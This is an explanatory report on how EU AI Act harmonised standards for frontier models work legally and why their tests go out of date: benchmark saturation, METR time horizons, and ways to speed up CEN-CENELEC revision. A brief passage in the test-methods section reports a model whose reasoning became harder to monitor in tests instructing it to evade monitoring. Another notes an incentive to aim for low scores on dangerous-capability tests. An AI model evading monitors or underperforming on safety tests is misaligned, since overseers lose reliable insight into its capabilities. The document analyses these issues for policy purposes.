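# How technical standards for frontier AI can be kept up to date

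## What does following a European AI standard give a company in law?

A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use. It may set the dimensions of a plug, the way a laboratory tests toys for lead, or the records a software company keeps of faults in its product. Companies choose whether to follow standards, but when a company follows certain standards in the European Union, the authorities must start by assuming that it has met the legal duties those standards cover. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends this arrangement to artificial intelligence. The Act's rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models.

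The practice of giving companies a legal advantage for following a standard comes from product law, where a good test method may remain useful for many years. Methods for testing and securing frontier models change within months, while a standard takes years to write and approve. Frequent revision would keep standards closer to current methods, but each revision also makes companies less certain of what they can rely on. How much revision the law can accommodate depends on what the advantage consists of, when it begins and what can end it.

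### From a legal duty to a presumption

The AI Act mostly states the results companies must achieve. Its high-risk category covers AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and in the safety functions of regulated products. A company whose AI system falls in this category must run a risk management system and make human oversight possible. The Act leaves it to standards to specify which tests the company's engineers should run and what they should record in the log.

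The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets the procedure for requesting European standards and recognises three standardisation organisations: the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that sets the standard's required content and deadline. A committee of member states votes on the request, and the standardisation organisation then has one month to say whether it accepts.

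JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the European AI standards. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, experts from industry, academia and civil society take part in the drafting through their national standards body. Several EU officials attend as "European Counsellors", who check whether the drafts match the Act and flag quality problems early but do not write the text. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standardisation bodies may decide to accept a request, or to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard written in response to one.

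The text then has to pass two checks. The Commission and the standardisation organisation together compare it with the request, and the Commission judges whether it meets the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If it does, the Commission must publish the standard's reference "without delay" in the Official Journal of the EU, where EU law is published. This step is called citation. The 2012 regulation does not specify a number of days for either check.

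A European AI standard gives a company nothing in law until the Commission cites it by publishing its reference. This is true even of a harmonised standard that is finished and on sale, because the regulation defines a harmonised standard by its origin, as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC also produce lighter documents, which the regulation calls "European standardisation deliverables". The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish references to these.

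Following a respected international standard does not by itself help a company in law either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 and known to many companies, describes how to set up a management system for AI. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard for the Act.

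### What the presumption covers and how it can fail

A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which in practice moves the burden of proof. The European Commission explains that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. A company that has worked out its own method must itself show that the method meets the legal duty. The presumption helps a good deal in a field where experts disagree about what a sound test looks like.

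Suppose a cited standard prescribes tests for whether a model can help a novice break into a computer network. A company runs them as written and the model stays under the limit. If an authority later concludes that the tests were too weak, it has to prove that the company fell short of its duty under the Act; the company does not have to prove that the tests were good enough. The authority may well succeed, for instance with new evidence of what the model can do, because the Act sets the duty and the standard is only one accepted way of meeting it.

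The presumption also covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard under the AI Act will have an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, which a lawyer will probably check first. If the annex links the clauses on testing to the Act but contains nothing on incident reporting, the company gets the presumption for its testing but not for its reporting, even if it reports incidents well.

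The reference of a European standard includes the year of its edition. EN 18286:2026, for example, is the 2026 edition of a standard on quality management for the AI Act. If JTC 21 rewrote it in 2028, the Commission would have to assess and cite EN 18286:2028 before anyone could draw a presumption from it. Until then, only the older edition would have that legal effect, even if the new one were better. This hardly matters for a standard on office chairs, but it is the central difficulty for a standard on testing frontier models, where the new edition may exist precisely because the old tests no longer work.

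A standard can also lose its citation. If a member state or the European Parliament considers that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the law, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission consults the relevant committee or sectoral experts and then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. This decision goes through the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states can block the Commission. Withdrawal takes the presumption away from everybody who uses the standard, whereas a rebuttal concerns one company's conduct.

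Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. General-purpose models undergo no such assessment before they reach the market, so the presumption of conformity is the only legal benefit their providers get.

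### The duties on providers of general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The AI Act places duties on all providers of such models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. It places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a threshold that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review.

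The duties on all providers stand in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. A provider must

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
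- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds the duties that matter most for frontier safety. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the text of the evaluation duty, which calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state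 of the art".

The duty under the Act depends on the state of the art, so it can change without anyone amending the Act, but a cited standard stays as it was when it was finished. A company that faithfully follows a 2028 edition in 2030 would still have its presumption of conformity, even if every serious laboratory had since abandoned that edition's tests. The presumption would last until the authority had proved its case or the Commission had withdrawn the citation.

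Article 40(1) gives high-risk systems and general-purpose models a presumption of conformity if they conform to harmonised standards, or parts of them, whose references are published in the Official Journal. Article 53(4) repeats the rule for the duties on all providers of general-purpose models, "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Article 55(2), which EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, does the same for the systemic-risk duties.

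Both paragraphs also set out what a provider can do without a standard. It may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", and the Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice for this purpose. But a code gives no presumption of conformity, a benefit the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

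The words "until a harmonised standard is published" are ambiguous. CEN and CENELEC publish a standard when they put it on sale, and the Commission publishes its reference later, if at all. If "published" means put on sale, a provider could lose its right to rely on the code some months before the presumption of conformity becomes available. Reading it as the publication of the reference avoids this gap and fits Article 40(1) better, but the paragraph itself does not rule out the other reading.

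The Commission requests, assesses and cites the standard, and it also supervises the providers of general-purpose models. To rebut the presumption, it would have to argue that a company failed to comply with the law while following a standard the Commission itself had approved. It would probably do so rarely, and press for a revision of the standard instead.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change any of these rules. Its list of changes goes from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6), which concerns the assessment of codes of practice, so Articles 51 to 55 remain as adopted in 2024. Article 40(1) is also unchanged.

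### Where the standards stand in October 2026

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and none is in preparation under the two requests now in force. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Both organisations accepted it. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* shows that M/593 was not enough because it addressed the technical areas of a proposal, whereas the finished Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amendment, M/613, has since been added.

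Both concern high-risk systems. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

Some of these words would also fit a frontier model, but the requested standards cover AI systems and the requirements for high-risk ones. In its request under the final Act, the European Commission justifies the standards on the grounds of free movement of high-risk AI systems and fair competition among the companies that deal in them.

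Progress has been slow even there. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, more than three years after the first request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Adoption has not yet given the standard a presumption of conformity, and there is no sign so far that it has been cited in the Official Journal.

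A search of public sources up to early October 2026 found no standardisation request for general-purpose models, either issued or in draft. Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to issue requests without undue delay, but for general-purpose models it adds the words "as applicable", which leave room for waiting. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission has chosen to wait so that it can test the Code of Practice first and draw on the experience. He warned that companies could remain without legal certainty until at least 2030.

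That is one journalist's projection, but the record on high-risk systems makes it plausible. If the Commission issued a request today and JTC 21 worked as fast as it did on EN 18286, the first standard would arrive towards the end of 2029 and would still need to be assessed and cited. The amending regulation does not speed this up. It adds to Article 40(2) a duty to request further standardisation work without undue delay, but only so that companies can comply jointly with the high-risk rules and EU product laws.

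The European Union's amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply. It lists the delayed preparation of standards among the reasons why compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. But the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties that already apply to providers of general-purpose models. These providers must already evaluate their models to the state of the art, although they have no standard to follow and no date for one.

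The delay has some benefit. A standard written in 2024 would have locked in that year's test methods, and the Commission would now have to replace it. Waiting keeps bad tests out of the Official Journal, but in the meantime companies have to guess which tests will satisfy the regulator.

### Five questions about legal certainty

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires of them and when those requirements take effect. Officials and companies both invoke it, often to support opposite conclusions, so it helps to break it into questions with definite answers. The answers below are for a cited harmonised standard.

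1. **Who decides a change?** Power is split. The national standardisation bodies decide on a revision, and the Commission decides whether the revised edition gets a citation. The Commission can ask for a revision but cannot write one into the standard. It has a freer hand with parts of the law itself, since Article 53(6) lets it amend the lists of required documentation by delegated act, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council.

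2. **How much notice do companies get?** Standardisation organisations must publish a work programme at least once a year, with the standards they intend to prepare or amend. An attentive company will therefore see a revision coming well ahead. The date of citation is harder to foresee, and the 2012 regulation sets no minimum interval between the citation of a new edition and the moment it matters.

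3. **Is the text public?** Only the reference appears in the Official Journal. The regulation encourages national bodies to post abstracts free of charge and to offer small firms special rates, which implies that the full text normally costs money. The drafting has drawn criticism too: the European Ombudsman took up a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about whether the Commission ensures that the work on AI standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable.

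4. **Which version applies on a given day?** This is where the system does best. The cited edition applies, the year in its reference identifies it, and the Official Journal fixes the date. A company or a judge can settle the question in minutes. The price is that the edition in force may not be the best one available.

5. **What can a company still rely on after the change?** The general rules are thin here. The Commission can keep a reference, restrict it or withdraw it, but the 2012 regulation contains no rule to protect a company that built its compliance on the old edition. The Commission can soften the change with a coexistence period, during which the old and the new edition both give a presumption, and it has to settle the length each time. A company that has spent a year and several million euros testing a model to one edition will care about that length more than about almost anything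 in the standard itself.

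## Which parts of a frontier AI standard go out of date, and how fast?

The parts of a standard go out of date at very different speeds. A duty to keep records of safety tests could remain unchanged for decades, while a limit on a particular test score can become meaningless within months. A standard for frontier models might contain four kinds of clause. The invented examples below refer to ExploitBench, an existing test of whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

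| Kind of content | Example clause | What makes it go out of date | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process duty | "The provider shall identify the model's systemic risks, name a person responsible for each, and record how it assessed them." | A change in how companies build or release models | Ten years or more |
| Test method | "The provider shall test whether the model, with its safeguards off, can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks." | New ways of using models, or models that behave differently under test | A few years |
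| Named benchmark | "The provider shall run ExploitBench and report the score." | Models reach the top score, or the answers enter their training data | Months to two years |
| Numerical pass mark | "A model that scores above 50% on ExploitBench requires the security measures in clause 9." | Whatever ages the benchmark, and any change in test settings | Months |

The lifetimes are rough estimates, and only those for benchmarks and pass marks have much measurement behind them.

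### Named benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The host of *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode from the research organisation Epoch AI, says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two. According to *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), benchmarks saturate because models become more capable and because many test sets have probably entered their training data. A high score may therefore mean that a model has the skill or that it was trained on the questions, and a regulator cannot tell which from the score alone.

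FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. Epoch AI's benchmark consists of research-level mathematics problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, condensing some weeks of work into a question whose answer a program can check. A model may run Python code while it works and gets a point only for the right answer. When Epoch released the original 50 problems on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5% according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), or 6.3% according to an early report by AI World. Epoch AI later reported 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

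In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's newest model scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the rise from 38% may come from the corrections. QbitAI reports that Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated because each problem had been solved by at least one model.

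OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to be wary of the company's own score. The older results are somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and only 25% of the others. The samples are too small for that difference to mean much, but it does not suggest that the model had seen the answers.

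Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of abstract turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, according to the April revision of its launch paper. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. The model played through ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that lets every company's model play on the same terms.

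Neither publisher foresaw this. According to QbitAI, Epoch once wrote beside its sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 questions for decades. ARC Prize expected models to still need more moves than people even when they won, but Astra, in a setup tailored to it, used fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. If the people who built these tests misjudged how long they would last, a committee drafting a standard probably couldn't set a reliable expiry date for a benchmark.

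Publishers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the replacement starts to go out of date too. In September 2026, Epoch AI released a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two and four other models solved none, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch already warns that solutions will end up in training data, and it can compare later models only on the problems that were still unsolved when those models finished training. A standard that named this benchmark would need to specify what to do as the number of usable problems falls.

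### Pass marks

A model's score depends on how the tester runs it. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the tester allowed. It scored 99.9% on a different harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already reported a threefold gain from the same two changes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If a standard required extra safeguards for scores above 70%, Astra would need them with the second harness but not the first.

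The budget also affects the score. Epoch AI allowed $300 per problem for the Erdős scores. When it made further attempts with more money and other setups, Astra's total rose from two solved problems to five, and the cost rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000. A committee that wants a meaningful pass mark must therefore specify the harness, the reasoning effort and the budget along with the required score. All of these can go out of date before the benchmark does, for example when companies start to sell a model with better memory than the harness allows.

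### Test methods

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to avoid a ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty; a model often finishes the tasks much faster than a person.

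The measure still needs tasks long enough that the best models fail them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The enlarged suite had covered the top models for a little over three months. By August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the measure as having saturated.

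The tasks went out of date faster than the method. METR's current version follows the same procedure as the original of March 2025 and could continue with longer tasks, although someone would have to write them and pay people to spend days on each. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer tasks may be harder, so the gap does not show how much Astra's original score depended on old vulnerabilities in its training data. Even so, a clause that told companies to use recent vulnerabilities would still produce a useful measurement, unlike one that named the original ExploitBench.

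Methods also go out of date, but more slowly. For years, researchers tested reasoning with written questions that were easy to mark and took an expert a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this approach "now obsolete". It suggests using images, longer tasks, human judges or problems that nobody has solved, all of which take more time and money. A method can also fail without models reaching top scores on a benchmark. In tests that told the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A standard that relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions would have been less effective for Astra than for its predecessor.

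### Six doublings in two years

METR's horizons also allow a simple calculation of the mismatch. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put their doubling time at roughly four months. A document that takes 24 months to write then spans six doublings, and

2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64.

Suppose a committee starts work when the best model has a horizon of one hour, and designs its tests around tasks of that length. By publication the horizon would be 64 hours. It would have passed 16 hours, the point where METR's current suite stops being reliable, eight months before the committee finished.

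The calculation illustrates the mismatch but is not a forecast, because the result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, which gives a factor of 11 over two years. METR's January 2026 update found a doubling every 89 days since 2024, which gives a factor of close to 300. The horizons themselves are also uncertain. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human task times might lower the figures for frontier models by about 30%, and it cannot rule out a 60% cut. The suite also no longer measures the best models well, so nobody can use it to check whether the trend continues.

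The factor of 64 also describes only one kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as dangerous or a standard 64 times as outdated. For example, a clause that requires a named person to answer for each risk works equally well whether models can complete one-hour or 64-hour tasks.

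### Would process duties alone be enough?

If process duties hardly go out of date, the committee could write only those and let each company choose its tests. The standard would tell a provider to identify risks, test for them by suitable methods, record the results and assign responsibility. It would need little revision, so the Commission would seldom have to assess and cite a new edition, and companies could rely on the same text for years. A company could also adopt a better test the week it appeared. If the standard instead fixed a benchmark, the company would have a reason to keep running the old test, because that test would give it the presumption of conformity.

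If a standard names no specific test, nobody can prepare a model for one years ahead, which is another advantage. Companies sometimes tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing". On a test for dangerous abilities, they would instead be tempted to aim for a low score, because it would spare them expensive safeguards.

Even process duties can go out of date. A clause that requires testing before release relies on the model's abilities staying roughly the same afterwards. Epoch AI points out that such testing sets no upper bound on a model's abilities if the model can improve through practice. Epoch looks for this by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and so far the models have learned little. If that changed, the committee would have to rewrite the process too. Still, such a revision might be needed once a decade, while a list of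 benchmarks might need revising several times a year.

The serious objection is that two companies could follow the standard and still reach opposite conclusions about the safety of equivalent models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, 30.3% on a second test of the same skill called ExploitGym, and 5.5% on the version with recent vulnerabilities. Suppose two companies have models exactly like it. One runs ExploitBench, concludes that its model is good at hacking and applies strict safeguards. The other runs only the test with recent vulnerabilities, records a score of 5.5% and releases the model with light safeguards. Both have followed the standard, because they identified the risk, tested for it, recorded the result and named someone responsible. Both can also defend their choice of test, since the older benchmark may overstate the model's ability and the newer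 one may be too difficult.

If the Commission cited such a standard, both companies would have the same presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubted the second company would have no agreed test to point to. The presumption would usefully confirm that a company had a process, but it would give little indication of whether the model was safe to release.

A standard without any protocols arguably does not cover the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools". Companies that follow it would then be presumed to comply on risk management and record-keeping but not on evaluation, where they most need to know what the regulator will accept. The Commission could read the article more generously, but it is hard to call a text a standardised protocol if it lets every company pick its own test.

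A committee could narrow the gap with durable clauses about the quality of tests. It could require

- tasks that date from after the end of the model's training;
- at least one test on which the best available models still fail often;
- the same tools, memory and reasoning effort that customers will get, or better;
- a published record of all these settings, so that others can repeat the test.

None of these clauses names a benchmark, and they would probably last about as long as a test method does. They would also have ruled out some poor choices, such as relying on ExploitBench alone for a model like Astra, which scores 100% on it, or relying on a score from a harness that limited the model's performance. They would not have settled the case of the two companies, however, because the test with recent vulnerabilities meets the requirement for fresh tasks and leaves plenty of room for higher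 scores. To make those two companies test alike, someone has to name the tests and keep the list current.

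## Can standards bodies revise their standards faster?

The committee that wrote a standard could keep its list of tests current if it could revise the standard often enough. JTC 21 has not yet revised any standard for the AI Act, but it has taken one from the Commission's request to citation: EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers who follow it now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act.

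### Forty-one months for one standard

A European standard starts as a work item, an entry in a committee's programme with a title, a scope and target dates. A working group of experts then drafts the text. For EN 18286 this was Working Group 2 of JTC 21. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body and the national bodies say whether they support the text. The working group deals with the comments and sends out a final version, which the national bodies accept or reject in a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC then ratify the standard, the national bodies publish it, and the Commission assesses it and decides whether to cite it.

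| Stage | Dates for EN 18286 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Request, work item and drafting | 22 May 2023 to 30 October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry, handling of comments, formal vote | 30 October 2025 to 11 June 2026 | 7 months |
| Ratification | 11 June to 12 July 2026 | 1 month |
| Publication, Commission assessment, citation | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, gives the date of the enquiry, and a later entry in the same catalogue, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the date the vote ended. An enquiry normally lasts about three months and a formal vote about two, so the experts probably spent a little over two months on the comments and the final text.

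Drafting took more than 70% of the time. A Council of the European Union timeline gives April 2025 as the original deadline for all the requested standards and August 2026 as the new one. By April 2025, CEN and CENELEC had told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. Smith, in *What happened*, attributes the delay partly to the size and diversity of JTC 21, which has to reach consensus, and partly to the Commission's request for standards in areas that had no state of the art to write down. Both problems would be at least as bad for frontier models.

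The drafters also had to start before the law was final, and the draft of EN 18286 reached enquiry fifteen months after the final Act entered into force. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts then in progress and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. A later revision would start from a settled law and an existing text, so it would probably take less than 41 months. But the dates show that a shortcut at the end of the procedure cannot save much time if the drafting still takes years.

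### What each shortcut saves

CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years of publication to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. A committee can bring this review forward. That removes idle time before the work begins, but the revision still has to go through every stage in the table. The benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after fourteen months. A committee that began revising a standard on the day it was published, and worked twice as fast as JTC 21 did on EN 18286, would still finish half a year too late to replace such a benchmark.

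An amendment saves more time, mostly in drafting, because the committee changes a few clauses without reopening the rest. The changed clauses still need an enquiry, a formal vote and their own citation. After a second amendment to the European standard for children's high chairs, for example, the Commission had to replace the reference EN 14988:2017+A1:2020 with EN 14988:2017+A2:2024.

A corrigendum is quicker still, but it can only correct mistakes. If a table gives a limit as 5% where the members had agreed on 50%, CEN and CENELEC can correct it without asking the members to agree again. They cannot use a corrigendum to replace a saturated benchmark, because the benchmark was not a mistake when the members approved it.

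The committee could also write a Technical Specification, a lighter document that needs less consensus than a full standard. CEN and CENELEC say that one takes 24 months on average and 18 at best. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 23-fold in 18 months. A Technical Specification also gives no presumption of conformity. It may still be worth writing, because companies can try out its test methods before the committee puts them into a standard.

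The remaining option is to publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry. This skips the formal vote, which takes about two months, and most of the work on the final text. CEN and CENELEC chose this shortcut for their AI Act standards.

### The October 2025 package

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted the package at a meeting from 14 to 16 October 2025, with a target of the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would then circulate each draft to the responsible working group "for information and final comments", before it went to public enquiry as usual.

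If the enquiry had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 would begin work on the next version immediately after publication and address the comments from the enquiry in that version. CEN and CENELEC called the package temporary and said they had consulted their institutional partners and associations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers.

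The drafting group mattered more than skipping the vote, because it dealt with the slowest stage. Consensus in a large committee takes time partly because any expert can reopen any sentence. A handful of people can agree on a text in weeks, and the rest of the committee can then comment on a complete draft. Skipping the vote could save a few months at most.

EN 18286 is the only confirmed result so far. It was probably not among the six delayed drafts, because it went to enquiry only two weeks after the boards met. It seems to have gone through a formal vote, since iTeh Standards recorded that a vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard that month, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. When the enquiry opened, the catalogue forecast publication for 31 January 2027. The standard came out about half a year earlier, apparently without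 using either of the package's shortcuts. Political pressure and a working group that handled comments quickly may have been enough to speed it up, although the forecast could also have been a cautious default.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. The rest of the suite will be a better test of the package than EN 18286, because it includes the subjects where experts disagree most about method, such as accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 covers quality management, which consists largely of process duties, the kind of requirement committees know best how to write. A standard for testing frontier models would look much more like the delayed drafts than like EN 18286.

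### Who can see and change a draft

A small drafting group gives a few people a lot of influence over a text with legal effects. ANEC, the European association that represents consumers in standardisation, accepts that standards should arrive on time. Its general position, in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, is that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or the quality of standards. It adds that consumers and other public interests still have little representation in many national committees. This matters because the national bodies cast the votes under the normal procedure.

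CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone, so the process is still public. Anyone can still comment, but a comment has less effect under the accelerated procedure. For example, a consumer group might read a draft during the enquiry and find that a company could pass a test by switching off the feature that causes the harm. Under the normal procedure, the working group can close that gap before the formal vote, whereas under the accelerated one, CEN and CENELEC can publish the draft with the gap and leave it to be fixed in the next version. If the Commission cites the first version, companies can rely on the faulty test until a later edition replaces it.

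Trade unions have worked on the same problem from inside the committee. In January 2023, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Small Business Standards started a task group on inclusiveness in JTC 21, which ETUC has led since. ETUC's public *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which helps people outside the committee follow the work, reported in December 2025 that the Commission wanted to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were in place. Under that proposal, a slow private committee could have delayed workers' legal protection, so unions have a reason to want faster standards as well as a say in writing them.

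Speed and inclusiveness do not always conflict. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that long procedures and the cost of taking part in them are among the main obstacles for associations such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standardisation work, including on AI. It can more easily pay an expert for six months than for three years, so a short procedure with a place in the drafting group could suit it better than a long one in which it has the right to attend every meeting but lacks the money to do so.

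Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 that large technology companies dominate JTC 21, and that the public can see neither the experts' affiliations nor the minutes. The group wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, and wants consultants to disclose their clients. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into this lack of public information in September 2025. She noted that the Commission had said it was not responsible for how standards organisations work, and found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail.

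The Commission's reply of February 2026 accepts that responsibility but rejects most of the demands. Its main points are these:

- Draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect before citation. The Court's 2024 ruling in *Public.Resource.Org*, which opened up finished harmonised standards, therefore does not cover them.
- Disclosing drafting documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.
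- The conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their expertise.
- In a questionnaire among the committee's experts, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

The last figure is weaker than it looks, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the members and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants to know. A headcount also does not show who writes the text. The third point is more convincing as an argument against excluding industry, but it does not explain why the experts cannot name their employers.

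In April 2026 the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had explained its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness. She found the question of transparency still open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Court had never decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

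Publishing the drafters' names and meeting minutes would hardly slow the committee down, because it adds no stage to the procedure. It also becomes more useful as the drafting group gets smaller. The main trade-off is between speed and commenters' right to a reply before the standard is published.

### Faster drafting needs faster citation

CEN and CENELEC control the process up to publication, but the presumption of conformity depends on what the Commission does afterwards. Even standards bodies don't always make this distinction clear. On 23 July 2026, BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body, presented the British edition of EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). A company that bought the standard that day and relied on the announcement would have wrongly believed, for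 the next 83 days, that following the standard gave it that presumption.

No official average for citation delays is available, but some recent cases give an idea of the range. Where only the year of an edition is known, the delays in the table run from the start or end of that year, whichever gives a safe limit.

| Standard | Citation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026, quality management for AI | 14 October 2026 | 3 months after adoption |
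| EN 18216:2026 and others, digital product passports | 15 July 2026 | 6½ months at most |
| EN 14988:2017+A2:2024, high chairs | 27 April 2026 | Almost 16 months at least |
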